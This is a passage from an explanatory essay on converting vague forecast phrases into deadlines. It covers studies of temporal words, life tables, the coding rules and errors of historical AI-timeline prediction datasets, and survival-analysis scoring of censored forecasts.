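Data from living people give similar figures. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* cites about 32 years for men and 26 for women in present-day hunter-gatherer societies. *A comparison of humans and baboons* used data from 1,548 Icelandic families, in which the fathers' average age was also 32. Researchers who need a single number often use a conventional one. The first study used 25 years, and *Linkage Disequilibrium Decay and Past Population History in the Human Genome* assumed 20 years for ancient populations and 30 for the twentieth century.

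A range of 25 to 32 years would therefore be fair for most modern predictions. Under that range, Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation" would fall due between 1992 and 1999. The 40 years that one grader allowed in the video-call example is longer than any of these estimates. A grader who wants to allow 40 years should find some sign in the text that "a generation" is meant loosely, as it sometimes is, for the time it takes today's children to reach middle age.

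### What people mean by "soon"

How long "soon" means depends heavily on what is about to happen. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, asked people to estimate the length of time implied by words such as "soon", "recent" and "just" in sentences about everyday acts. The estimates were longer for acts that people do rarely and for acts that take a long time. For example, "John has just married" allows a longer gap than "John has just smoked a cigarette".

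More recent work has measured this effect in detail, but only for words about the past. In *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues, 2024), English speakers read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and then rated how well the sentence "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. Each kind of event had its own survey of 100 people. For every time phrase tested, the ratings changed fastest with elapsed time for brushing teeth and slowest for marriage. The curves otherwise had much the same shape, as though the event had stretched or compressed the time scale.

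Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, turned this into a formula with two steps. The first converts the time since the event, *t*, into a number between 0 and 1:

*x* = Φ(*t* / *σ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. The spread *σ* belongs to the event. The second step gives the degree to which the phrase fits:

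fit = exp(−½((*x* − *μ*) / *s*)²)

Each phrase has its own values of *μ* and *s*, which are the same for every event. Since *t* appears only as a fraction of *σ*, doubling an event's spread doubles its time span for every phrase. The fitted spread was about 16 hours for brushing teeth and 4.4 years for marriage, roughly 2,500 times as long.

Putting the fitted values into the formula shows when each phrase passes the midpoint of the scale:

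| Event | "Recently" fits until about | "Long time ago" fits from about |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 2 hours | 9½ hours |
| Birthday | 1 month | 4 months |
| Year abroad | 4 months | 17 months |
| Marriage | 7½ months | 2 years 8 months |

These figures are rough. The model's predictions differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures also come from only six kinds of everyday event, and people may not use "soon" for the future the way they use "recently" for the past. A major invention happens once and its effects last for decades, so the pattern suggests that "soon" should cover a longer time for an invention than for a wedding, but the experiments don't show how much longer.

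Any number of years for "soon" is therefore a convention. A grader might allow 5 years on a strict reading and 15 on a generous one, and apply both to every speaker. A survey would be better, and *An open dataset of Chinese duration expressions* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to run one. The researchers asked 55 people which of 180 Chinese phrases could express a length of time, and had them estimate the length for those that could. They kept 84 phrases and published the mean, median and spread of the estimates. A grader could do the same for "soon", naming the technology in each sentence, and should use the median because a single answer of "500 years" can raise the mean a lot.

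### Converting "in my lifetime"

A grader needs a life table to turn "in my lifetime" into years. The usual table starts with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies the death rates at each age from a single calendar year to calculate how many reach each birthday. Remaining life expectancy at a given age is the average number of years that people who reach that age go on to live.

Rounded figures from US death rates in 2017 show how much the answer depends on who is speaking:

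| Speaker's age in 2017 | Years left, man | Years left, woman | Implied deadline, man | Implied deadline, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 52 | 2065 | 2069 |
| 50 | 30 | 33 | 2047 | 2050 |
| 65 | 18 | 21 | 2035 | 2038 |

If a man of 65 and a woman of 30 said the same sentence on the same day, their deadlines would be 34 years apart. The speaker's age affects the deadline much more than sex, which moves it by three or four years.

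The table should come from the year of the statement, since a speaker in 1950 faced higher death rates than one today. The speaker's actual date of death shouldn't replace it, because that would shorten the deadline for anyone who died young, which the speaker couldn't have foreseen. Life expectancy is also only an average, and many people expect to beat it, as Brooks apparently did. A later date, such as the speaker's 95th birthday, is therefore worth recording too. Testing whether forecasters place breakthroughs within their own lifetimes requires the same conversion.

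"In our lifetime" is looser because "our" includes the audience. If a 65-year-old man said it to a class of 20-year-olds in 2017, his life expectancy would put the deadline in 2035, while theirs would put it in the 2070s. Unless the text suggests otherwise, the grader might use the speaker's lifetime for the earliest deadline and the audience's for the latest.

### Fixing the deadline before checking the outcome

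Even with good evidence, a grader who knows when the event happened may lean towards the deadline that gives the expected verdict. It is safer to divide the work:

1. One person copies out the prediction with enough of the surrounding text to show its meaning, adds the statement date and the speaker's age and sex, and removes the speaker's name and any hint of the outcome.
2. Two readers work separately. Each goes down the ranking of evidence and writes down the earliest and latest reasonable deadline, or "none" if the wording sets no limit.
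3. Each reader records the reason in a sentence, such as "listed before 2010 in the chronology".
4. They compare notes. If their ranges overlap, the record keeps the earlier of the two earliest dates and the later of the two latest dates. If they don't overlap, a third reader decides, or the claim is left out with both readings on file.
5. Only after the record is final does anyone look up the fulfilment date.

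Two readers are better than one because people differ in how they read vague words. The closest evidence comes from research on words for probability. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews of that research found that individuals interpret these words consistently but differ substantially from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50 percent chance while another takes it to mean at least 75. A single reader could therefore convert hundreds of phrases to dates consistently and still disagree with most people. Some studies also found that a person's own reading shifts with the context, which is a reason for readers to record why they chose each date.

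### Licklider's "10 or 500"

J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is a hard case for this procedure. Licklider argued that people and computers would soon think together as close partners, and that machines might eventually manage without the people. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that "it would be 1980" before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He wrote that this would leave about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

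If the excerpt stops one sentence too early, readers will see a forecast that the partnership would end in 1980. In the next sentence, Licklider says that the 15 years he allowed for the partnership may be "10 or 500". With five years added for development, it would end between 1975 and 2465. One reader might record those two dates, while another might decide that "10 or 500" meant nobody knew and record the deadline as "none". Under either reading, the forecast can't be judged false before 2465, because machines did not take over before 1975.

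The paper contains other undated claims, and they come out quite differently:

| Licklider's wording | Evidence | Earliest deadline | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and computers tightly coupled "in not too many years" | five years to develop the partnership; a "thinking center" with its functions in 10 or 15 years | 1965 | 1975 |
| Years of partnership "may be 10 or 500" | his own numbers, after five years of development | 1975 | 2465, or none |
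| Machines outdo the brain in most functions "in due course" | nothing that sets a limit | none | none |

Licklider stated the first as a hope and the third as a possibility, without committing himself to either, but readers can still interpret their timing. In the first row, dated claims in the same text narrow a phrase that would otherwise be nearly useless for setting a deadline. In the third row, readers have to accept that there is no deadline.

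The study group's estimate is a separate prediction and should have its own entry. "It would be 1980 before" can mean that the machines would arrive in about 1980, or only that they would not arrive sooner. Licklider's arithmetic assumes the first meaning, which makes the estimate too optimistic. The estimate was correct if the group meant the second, which is similar to Brooks's "no earlier than" claims. The group's own report would be better evidence of what it meant than Licklider's one-sentence summary.

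### Objections to inferred deadlines

Famous predictions are hard to read blind. Anyone who knows the history of computing will recognise Licklider's paper without his name on it, and may know that Douglas Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, on-screen editing and shared documents in 1968. If a grader counts that demonstration as the close partnership Licklider hoped for, the prediction missed the 1965 deadline by three years but met the 1975 one seven years early. A reader who knows about the demonstration may find 1975 the more natural choice without noticing why.

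Asking readers who know the outcome to ignore it probably won't be enough. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Fischhoff studied judgments of probability, and judgments of deadlines might differ, but hindsight probably affects them too. For well-known cases, a grader can instead decide in advance how many years each phrase means and apply that rule every time, as compilers of AI prediction datasets have done. This ignores some of the context but leaves less room for hindsight.

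Charity causes a similar problem when the grader admires the speaker. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, credited him with 86 percent accuracy. That figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and adds 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without the 12, it falls to 78 percent. The extra time explains little of the gap between Diamandis's figure and Luu's 7 percent. Most of the gap must come from other choices, such as which predictions to count and how strictly to read the event. Extensions are easy to spot here because the predictions had dates. If an admirer reads "soon" as 20 years for Kurzweil and 5 for somebody else, nobody can detect the extension unless the admirer recorded the reasons. Removing names helps, and so does giving the same sentence to other readers under a different name to see whether they choose a different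 deadline.

A longer deadline helps an optimist who said that a machine would arrive "in my lifetime" and hurts a sceptic who said that it would not. A grader who always picks the longer reading to be generous is therefore generous only to optimists.

The most basic objection to inferring a deadline is that the speaker may not have had a date in mind. In that case, a 15-year deadline for "soon" doesn't reflect anything the speaker meant. The vagueness may even have helped the speaker. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* argues that vague wording persuades partly by avoiding precise content that listeners could recognise as false.

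An inferred deadline can still reflect what a listener was entitled to expect. Somebody who told investors in 1990 that a product was coming "soon" gave them a reason to invest then, whatever the speaker privately believed. The fair verdict is that the claim was false on an ordinary reading of "soon", with the assumed number of years stated beside it. This wording makes no claim about what the speaker intended, and anyone who prefers a different number can change the verdict. TheOK method does not extend to "one day" or "in due course", which gave investors no deadline to hold the speaker to. For those phrases, both readers should write "none", and the claim should be left open or excluded from the count.

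## How datasets of AI predictions turn phrases into years

Having two readers weigh the context of every prediction is slow, so researchers comparing dozens of old forecasts usually apply fixed rules instead. The best-known dataset made this way is a collection of predictions about human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. Its compilers reduced each prediction to a single year to plot them all on one graph. Researchers still rely on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites one of its results with the warning that the dataset was limited.

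### What went into the collection

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for the work. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned it, years before he searched for long-range forecasts at Open Philanthropy. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards, Kaj Sotala sorted what they found, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford turned the predictions into dates.

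They kept 257 statements. In his blog post about the results, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong explains that they defined "prediction" broadly enough to include philosophical arguments, such as that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Of the 257, 95 "could be construed as giving timelines" for human-level AI. Armstrong stressed the word "construed" because very few speakers had named a year and given AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by then.

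The other 162 statements don't appear on the graphs. They include claims that AI is impossible, which give no year to plot. According to Armstrong, people made such claims very readily in the early days of computing, while later doubters were more inclined to say that AI would take a century or two. Only the later kind of claim can be plotted, so the graph shows no predictions from before the 1990s with horizons longer than fifty years, but many from afterwards, which makes doubt about AI look recent.

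An average of the early entries is therefore an average of optimists' predictions. The research group AI Impacts later edited the collection, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that six very early predictions all had horizons shorter than the median of 30 years. The probability of this by chance is one half to the sixth power, or 1.6 percent. The early predictors who gave dates were probably unusually hopeful, but six entries can't show what their contemporaries in general expected.

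### Armstrong and Sotala's rules

The conversion rules appear in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The aim was to find the speaker's median estimate, the year by which the speaker thought human-level AI was as likely as not. Armstrong applied four rules, shown here with invented examples:

1. If the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. "Between 2020 and 2045" becomes 2032.
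2. If the speaker gave a year with a 50 percent likelihood, he took that year.
3. If the source collected the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date. A panel that answers 2020, 2025, 2040, 2060 and 2200 becomes 2040.
4. If the speaker gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. "Superintelligence by 2060" becomes 2060.

In *AI timeline prediction data*, a note that accompanied the data, Armstrong added that he always chose either a date the speaker had predicted or the midpoint of a range.

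Armstrong's reason for the fourth rule was that the list contained few predictions of weaker or stronger AI, and about as many of one as of the other. A weaker machine should arrive before human-level AI and a superintelligent one after it, so the errors may roughly cancel in an average, though not for an individual prediction. For example, somebody who expects superintelligence by 2060 probably expects human-level AI sooner, so the recorded date will be too late.

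The third rule hides disagreement, such as the 2200 estimate in the invented panel. A commenter on Armstrong's post remembered a survey from the 1970s or 1980s in which some experts gave horizons of more than fifty years, and asked why a whole survey should count as one prediction when its published results could be split up. If the commenter remembered correctly, the early part of the graph lacks long horizons partly because of this rule and partly because claims of impossibility are missing.

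### "Within thirty years"

The rules don't settle what to do with phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century". Is each of them a range or an end date? Armstrong and Sotala raise this question themselves and report that Armstrong read extracts from the papers and made a judgement in each case. For a statement made in 2000, the two readings give these dates:

| Wording | As a range | Midpoint of the range | As an end date |
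|---|---|---|---|
| "within thirty years" | 2000–2030 | 2015 | 2030 |
| "during this century" | 2000–2100 | 2050 | 2100 |

"Within *n* years" said in year *s* becomes *s* + *n*/2 on the first reading and *s* + *n* on the second. The two dates are *n*/2 years apart, so the compiler's judgement matters more for longer predictions.

The midpoint reading also shortens horizons. It turns anything from "within thirty years" to "within fifty years" into a horizon of 15 to 25 years, which is where Armstrong and Sotala found the largest cluster of predictions. The paper doesn't give how many entries are worded this way, so the size of the effect is unclear.

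Both readings are valid, but they answer different questions. Someone who said "within thirty years" in 2000 predicted the event by 2030, so 2030 is the deadline. The midpoint, 2015, is a guess at the date the speaker privately thought most likely, which may instead have been 2028. If the midpoint is used as a deadline, a grader in 2020 would mark the prediction false even though it had ten years left. The same mistake can happen with an explicit range. "Between 2010 and 2030" becomes 2020 in the data, but the prediction can't be false before the end of 2030.

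Armstrong released one copy of the data with his estimated dates and another without them. He asked readers to make their own estimates from the second copy, to choose their criteria in advance, and to report the results whether or not they agreed with his. The data include his own 2007 prediction of AI for 2207, which he counted although by 2012 he no longer stood by the date.

### Two dates instead of one

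AI Impacts made its own estimates, but it used a different scheme. Instead of guessing the speaker's median, it recorded what the statement implied about two dates:

- **minPY**, the "minimum probable year", is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist.
- **maxIY**, the "maximum improbable year", is the latest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist.

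Many statements give only one of the two dates. "AI will not be here by 2080" has a maxIY of 2080. The speaker may also doubt that AI will exist in 2095, but didn't say so. The statement has no minPY because the speaker didn't say that AI will ever arrive. "AI will obviously exist before 3000" has a minPY of 3000 and no maxIY. "AI will arrive in about 2045" sets both dates at 2045, since the speaker expects no AI before then and AI afterwards.

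The table compares the two schemes, again for statements made in 2000. The last row applies AI Impacts' definitions to the phrase Armstrong had trouble with.

| Statement | maxIY | minPY | Armstrong and Sotala's single date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080 | none | not covered by the rules |
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | none | 3000 | 2500 or 3000 |
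| "AI will arrive within thirty years" | none | 2030 | 2015 or 2030 |

For a prediction such as "within thirty years", the scheme needs only the year by which the speaker has committed to AI existing, so nobody has to decide whether the phrase is a range. The scheme can also record dated doubts, such as the 2080 example. Rodney Brooks's labels fit it well. If the scheme covered robot hands, his forecast that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040 would have a maxIY of 2030 and a minPY of 2040. Armstrong's first rule would reduce the forecast to 2035 and lose both dates needed to tell whether Brooks was wrong.

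AI Impacts criticises reducing a prediction to a single date, and gives an example. If one person says in 2000 that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says it will come "within about 100 years", Armstrong and Sotala's method can give 2100 for the first and 2050 for the second. The speakers probably didn't mean to disagree by half a century, and may not have noticed the difference between their phrases. AI Impacts' scheme gives both statements a minPY of 2100.

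According to the same page, this method can also mislead. A person who says that AI will "obviously" exist before 3000 almost certainly expects it much sooner, but the spreadsheet shows 3000, and a reader who sees only the number can easily forget why. The recorded year also depends on the question asked. If a person who expects AI by 2020 is asked whether there will be AI in 2060 and says yes, the minPY is recorded as 2060. The minPY is therefore an upper limit on the year in which the speaker thinks AI becomes more likely than not. By the same reasoning, the maxIY is a lower limit. The speaker's median lies between them, and when one is missing, the median could be almost anywhere on the side without a limit.

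The labels are also easy to mix up. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reproduces a chart of these predictions with a caption that swaps the labels, giving maxIY as the date after which AI is more likely than not.

### How much the method changed the results

Before recoding the predictions, AI Impacts removed duplicates, entries that didn't seem to be about general AI, data whose collection appeared biased, and repeat predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. It also added some predictions that the original compilers had missed. These changes reduced the list from 95 entries to 65. Most of the deleted rows remain on a separate sheet with an explanation, so readers can restore them.

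| | Original list, single date | Edited list, single date | Edited list, minPY | Edited list, maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

As the first two columns show, the clean-up shrank the list by almost a third but left the median unchanged. Applying different dating methods to the edited list moved the median by three to seven years. This shift is smaller than the invented examples might suggest, partly because a statement like "in about 2045" gets the same date under every method. A median can also hide large changes in individual entries, since moving a prediction from 2050 to 2100 has no effect on a median of 2030.

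The means moved further, but AI Impacts calls them fairly meaningless because a few extreme dates dominate them. One prediction in the collection, made in 2012, is for the year 3012. In a list of 65, a single date a thousand years later than the rest raises the mean by about 15 years and hardly affects the median.

The list originally included summary results from large surveys as single predictions. AI Impacts removed them because people who volunteer a prediction in public may differ from people who answer a questionnaire. The survey dates tended to be later, by roughly a decade. In one set of interviews with AI researchers the median was 2062, compared with 2051 for public statements by similar people, although for researchers who worked specifically on general AI the survey dates were slightly earlier. The gap is hard to explain by how the predictions were coded, because survey answers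 are often true medians, whereas the dates recorded for public statements are upper limits. The people who made those statements may therefore have expected AI even earlier than the recorded dates.

### The column that did not mean "expert"

The compilers had to code expertise as well as dates. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and found the two graphs almost identical. They concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive. This became one of the paper's best-known claims, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that there was "no visible difference" between the groups.

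Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison rested on a mistake. She reported that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible answers, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 entries had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts.

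"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts said. Predictions that experts supported with a model or an argument went into the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups because each made more than one prediction and did not always support them in the same way. Brad Darrach, a journalist, was counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Grace noticed about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95 entries, so the column was related to expertise, but too loosely to support the finding.

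Armstrong then recalculated the results using four groups that AI Impacts had assigned by profession. The differences were easy to see:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from very few predictions. AI Impacts' edited list had only nine in the "others" group, three of them from before 2000. The percentages show that expectations varied with occupation, but not which group was right. The original comparison missed this variation because it sorted the predictions by something else.

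Sotala (2016) explained that the paper's flawed conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. He maintained that AI experts are still poor at predicting timelines, because they disagreed widely, many old predictions had already failed, and psychologists had found that people rarely become good at tasks that give them so little feedback.

The first of those arguments needs rechecking, because the paper had measured disagreement among "experts" with the same faulty column. Armstrong's new figures still support it. Among AI researchers who didn't specialise in general AI, about a quarter of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead and nearly a quarter fell more than 75 years ahead, so they can't all have been good forecasts. Sotala was also right that the mistake came to light only because he and Armstrong had published the data, since Grace couldn't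 have found it from the graphs.

### How a prediction about "a decade" became 2035

More recent collections have had the same difficulties with dates. Each year Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, gathers predictions about AI and grades those that have come due. *2025 in AI predictions* sorts the predictions under year headings. The 2035 heading originally included a claim by the research organisation Forethought that "a century of technological progress in a decade" was more likely than not.

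Forethought had predicted that once AI was powerful enough to transform research, a hundred years' worth of progress would fit into ten years. A commenter asked why this prediction had been dated 2035, and Forethought hadn't said that the ten years would start in 2025. Taylor replied that some passages had been confusing. Forethought had asked readers to imagine a century of developments squeezed into the decade after 1925, and elsewhere to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 happening in ten years. Taylor replaced the quotation with one that does belong under 2035, about how far companies could scale up AI training before running into limits, "likely well within a decade from now".

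The ten years in the original phrase are the length of the event, counted from an unknown starting date. If AI capable of transforming research arrived in 2032, the deadline would be 2042, and if it arrived in 2050, 2060. A compiler should record the claim as undated and keep the ten years as a condition. If nobody had asked, a grader in 2036 could have assumed the deadline was that year, which Forethought never said, and marked the prediction wrong.

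Taylor usually files a range under its last year. This is sensible for a list that people will use to check predictions when they fall due, but the headings don't all mean the same thing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave "Five to twenty" years until AI could learn as well as a human. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next paradigm in AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "decades away or longer". Counting from 2025, and taking "decades" to mean at least two, the different methods treat them as follows:

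| Speaker | Heading in the collection | Midpoint | maxIY | minPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | 2045 | 2037 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Byrnes | 2050 | 2040 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Ng | 2045 | none | 2045 | none |

Sutskever and Ng appear under the same heading, but 2045 is the latest date for Sutskever and the earliest for Ng. If such an AI arrives in 2035, Sutskever will have been right and Ng wrong. Taylor prints both quotations in full, so readers can see the difference, but a program that took only the names and years would record the same prediction for both men.

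### Half a year and thirty years

Forecasters face this problem even with their own old statements. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. After newspapers misreported how its views had changed, it published a history of them in early 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The history includes a chart of the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, had thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was as likely as not to arrive.

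Lifland plotted a bare year as its midpoint, so "2030" became 2030.5, because there was no record of which part of the year the speaker had meant. Where the wording was more exact, he followed it. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave a median of about the end of 2029, which became 2030.0. In November he said "around 2030", which was treated as a bare year and became 2030.5. The chart therefore shows his estimate moving by six months, though the actual change could have been anything from a few weeks to nearly a year. In January 2026 he gave December 2030, which became 2030.95 and needed no assumption about the time of year.

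Six months hardly matters over a horizon of several years, but another of Lifland's conversions matters much more. In 2018, Kokotajlo put a 30 percent chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040 but left no record of a median. Lifland wrote that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". By early 2020, Kokotajlo had raised the figure to 40 percent, and Lifland suggested a median of 2050 for that date.

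Getting from 30 percent to 50 percent requires an assumption about what happens after 2040. The simplest is that AI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. If the speaker gives it a probability *p* of arriving within *n* years of the statement date *s*, the median is then

*s* + *n* × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the 2018 statement, with *n* = 22 and *p* = 0.3, this gives about 2061, nine years earlier than Lifland's estimate. For the 2020 statement it gives about 2047, three years earlier than his. On his figures Kokotajlo's median fell by 20 years between the two statements, and on the constant-chance assumption it fell by 14. A person who thought that AI would probably come soon or not at all might have no median, because the probability might never reach 50 percent.

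Lifland had worked with Kokotajlo and could draw on more than the percentages, so his dates may be closer to what Kokotajlo believed. He also printed the original percentages beside his dates, with the word "maybe", so anyone who prefers 2061 can use that year instead.

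## Grading against a range of deadlines and counting late arrivals

Lifland gave one year for each of Kokotajlo's old statements and added "maybe". A grader who is unsure what a phrase meant can instead keep the whole range of possible deadlines and weight each one by how likely it is. The grader then gives a split verdict, such as one third correct and two thirds false. The method below illustrates this with ordinary probability, and graders have not adopted it as a standard.

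### A verdict in shares

Let *H* be the horizon, in years, that the speaker's words allowed. The grader doesn't know *H* but can judge how plausible each value is from the kinds of evidence used to infer a deadline. *F*(*t*) is the probability that *H* is *t* years or less.

If the event came *T* years after the statement, the prediction was in time as long as *H* was at least *T*:

credit = P(*H* ≥ *T*)

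When *F* is continuous, so that each single horizon has probability zero, this equals 1 − *F*(*T*). Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose half of all readers take a generation to be exactly 25 years and the other half take it to be 40. An event in year 25 meets both deadlines and earns full credit, but 1 − *F*(25) is only one half.

If the event has not come after *C* years, the claim is false on every reading whose deadline has passed:

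false share = *F*(*C*), open share = 1 − *F*(*C*)

"Within a generation" can be treated as a deadline between 20 and 35 years after the prediction, with every deadline in that range equally likely. If the event happens in year 30, it meets only the deadlines between years 30 and 35. Those cover 5 of the 15 years in the range, so the prediction gets one third of full credit. If nothing has happened by year 25, the deadlines between years 20 and 25 have passed, so the prediction is one third false and two thirds open.

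The same claim can produce both results. At year 25 it is one third false. Over the next five years another third of the readings expire, and when the event happens in year 30 the remaining third become correct. No reading changes from false to correct, so a verdict of "false" is still final. The method is also fair to sceptics. Someone who said the event would not happen within a generation gets two thirds credit when it happens in year 30.

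### How much depends on the range

Other graders would choose other distributions. A grader who trusts the geneticists' average of 26.9 years might use a bell curve centred on 27 with a standard deviation of three years. A grader who thinks people use the phrase loosely might spread the horizons evenly from 20 to 45 years.

| Horizons allowed | Credit, event in year 30 | Credit, event in year 35 | No event by year 25 |
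|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 20 to 35 | 33% | 0% | 33% false, 67% open |
| Bell curve around 27 | 16% | under 1% | 25% false, 75% open |
| Even from 20 to 45 | 60% | 40% | 20% false, 80% open |

The three graders agree on the facts, but the credit they give an event in year 30 ranges from 16 to 60 percent. For the invented prediction about video calls, which became common 35 years later, two graders give almost no credit and the third gives 40 percent. The formula still depends on the grader's judgement, but it puts that judgement in *F*, where a reader who disagrees can change it and redo the calculation.

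Some phrases, such as Licklider's "10 or 500", may set no time limit. If a quarter of readers read a phrase that way, *F* never rises above 75 percent. The claim then stays at least a quarter open until the event happens, when it gets at least a quarter of the credit, even centuries later.

Treating claims as independent when adding up their credits can make the margin of error far too narrow. Suppose twelve people each predicted an event "within a generation" and all twelve events came in year 30. If each prediction gets one third credit, the expected number of correct predictions is four. But if all twelve people meant the same thing by the phrase, the actual number is either twelve or zero.

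### Events that have not happened yet

*F* deals with doubt about what the speaker meant. The fulfilment date can also be unknown because the event had not happened when the grader stopped looking. Statisticians call such events censored and have long dealt with them in medicine, where many patients are still alive when a study ends. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records of more than 3 million patients, about 2.6 percent of whom had a recorded date of death. For the rest, the researchers knew only that death came after the last visit.

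A 1970 prediction that people would live on Mars was still unfulfilled in 2026, so the wait was at least 56 years. Dropping the case, or recording 2026 as the fulfilment date, would make technologies seem to arrive sooner than they do.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, includes each case for as long as someone observed it. The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve. For example, of five predictions that something was coming "soon", two might have come true, after 4 and 10 years, while the other three remain unfulfilled after 6, 15 and 20 years.

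In year 4 all five predictions are under observation and one comes true, which leaves 4/5 unfulfilled. By year 10 the six-year-old prediction has dropped out because it has been observed for only six years. One of the remaining three comes true in year 10, which leaves 2/3 of that group unfulfilled. Multiplying 4/5 by 2/3 gives 53 percent unfulfilled after ten years, or 47 percent fulfilled. A grader who ignored the unfulfilled predictions would have found 100 percent fulfilled, and one who counted them all as ten-year failures would have found 40 percent.

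The curve estimates how long things described as "soon" take to arrive. It does not show how long the speakers meant, and another fifty years of observation would not change that. A prediction can be censored, meaning it has no fulfilment date, and still be false, as with the household airships promised in 1900.

### Scoring rules for censored outcomes

Statisticians have also developed ways to score forecasts when some outcomes are censored. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, and in the rules below a lower number is better. A rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to improve their score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening within 20 years scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7²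 = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The censoring-weighted version, whose formula appears in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019), adjusts for cases that observers lost sight of. Let *Q*(*t*) be the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by year *t*, and *G*(*t*) the share of cases that observers can follow for more than *t* years. For a test at year 20, each case adds one of three amounts:

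- If the event came in year *T*, at or before year 20, the case adds (1 − *Q*(20))² / *G*(*T*), with *G* taken just before *T*.
- If observers know that it had not come by year 20, the case adds *Q*(20)² / *G*(20).
- If observation stopped before year 20 with no event, the case adds nothing.

Suppose observers can follow 80 percent of cases past year 8 and 50 percent past year 20. With the 70 percent forecast, an event in year 8 adds 0.09/0.8, or 0.11, and a case with no event by year 20 adds 0.49/0.5, or 0.98. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) gives the intuition that observers are more likely to lose a case the longer it goes on, so the long cases that remain have to stand in for the missing ones. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) points out that the lost cases still have some influence because they help to estimate *G*.

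This works only if the length of observation is independent of how long the event takes. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes that the usual estimate of *G* can otherwise be biased. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes a simulation in which a wrong forecast got a better Brier score than the true one because censoring depended on the characteristics of each case. Old predictions are likely to violate this condition. If a grader reviews every prediction in 2026, the date of each statement determines its length of observation, and predictions from the 1950s may differ in kind from those of the 1990s, as the early AI forecasts did.

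The remedy is simpler with a single review date. To test forecasts at 20 years, the grader uses only statements at least 20 years old. The grader leaves out younger ones, even if they have already come true, so that quick successes don't inflate the results.

Another rule, the continuous ranked probability score, judges the forecaster's whole curve of probabilities instead of one point on it. For an event in year *y*, the score is

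∫₀^*y* *Q*(*s*)² d*s* + ∫_*y*^∞ (1 − *Q*(*s*))² d*s*

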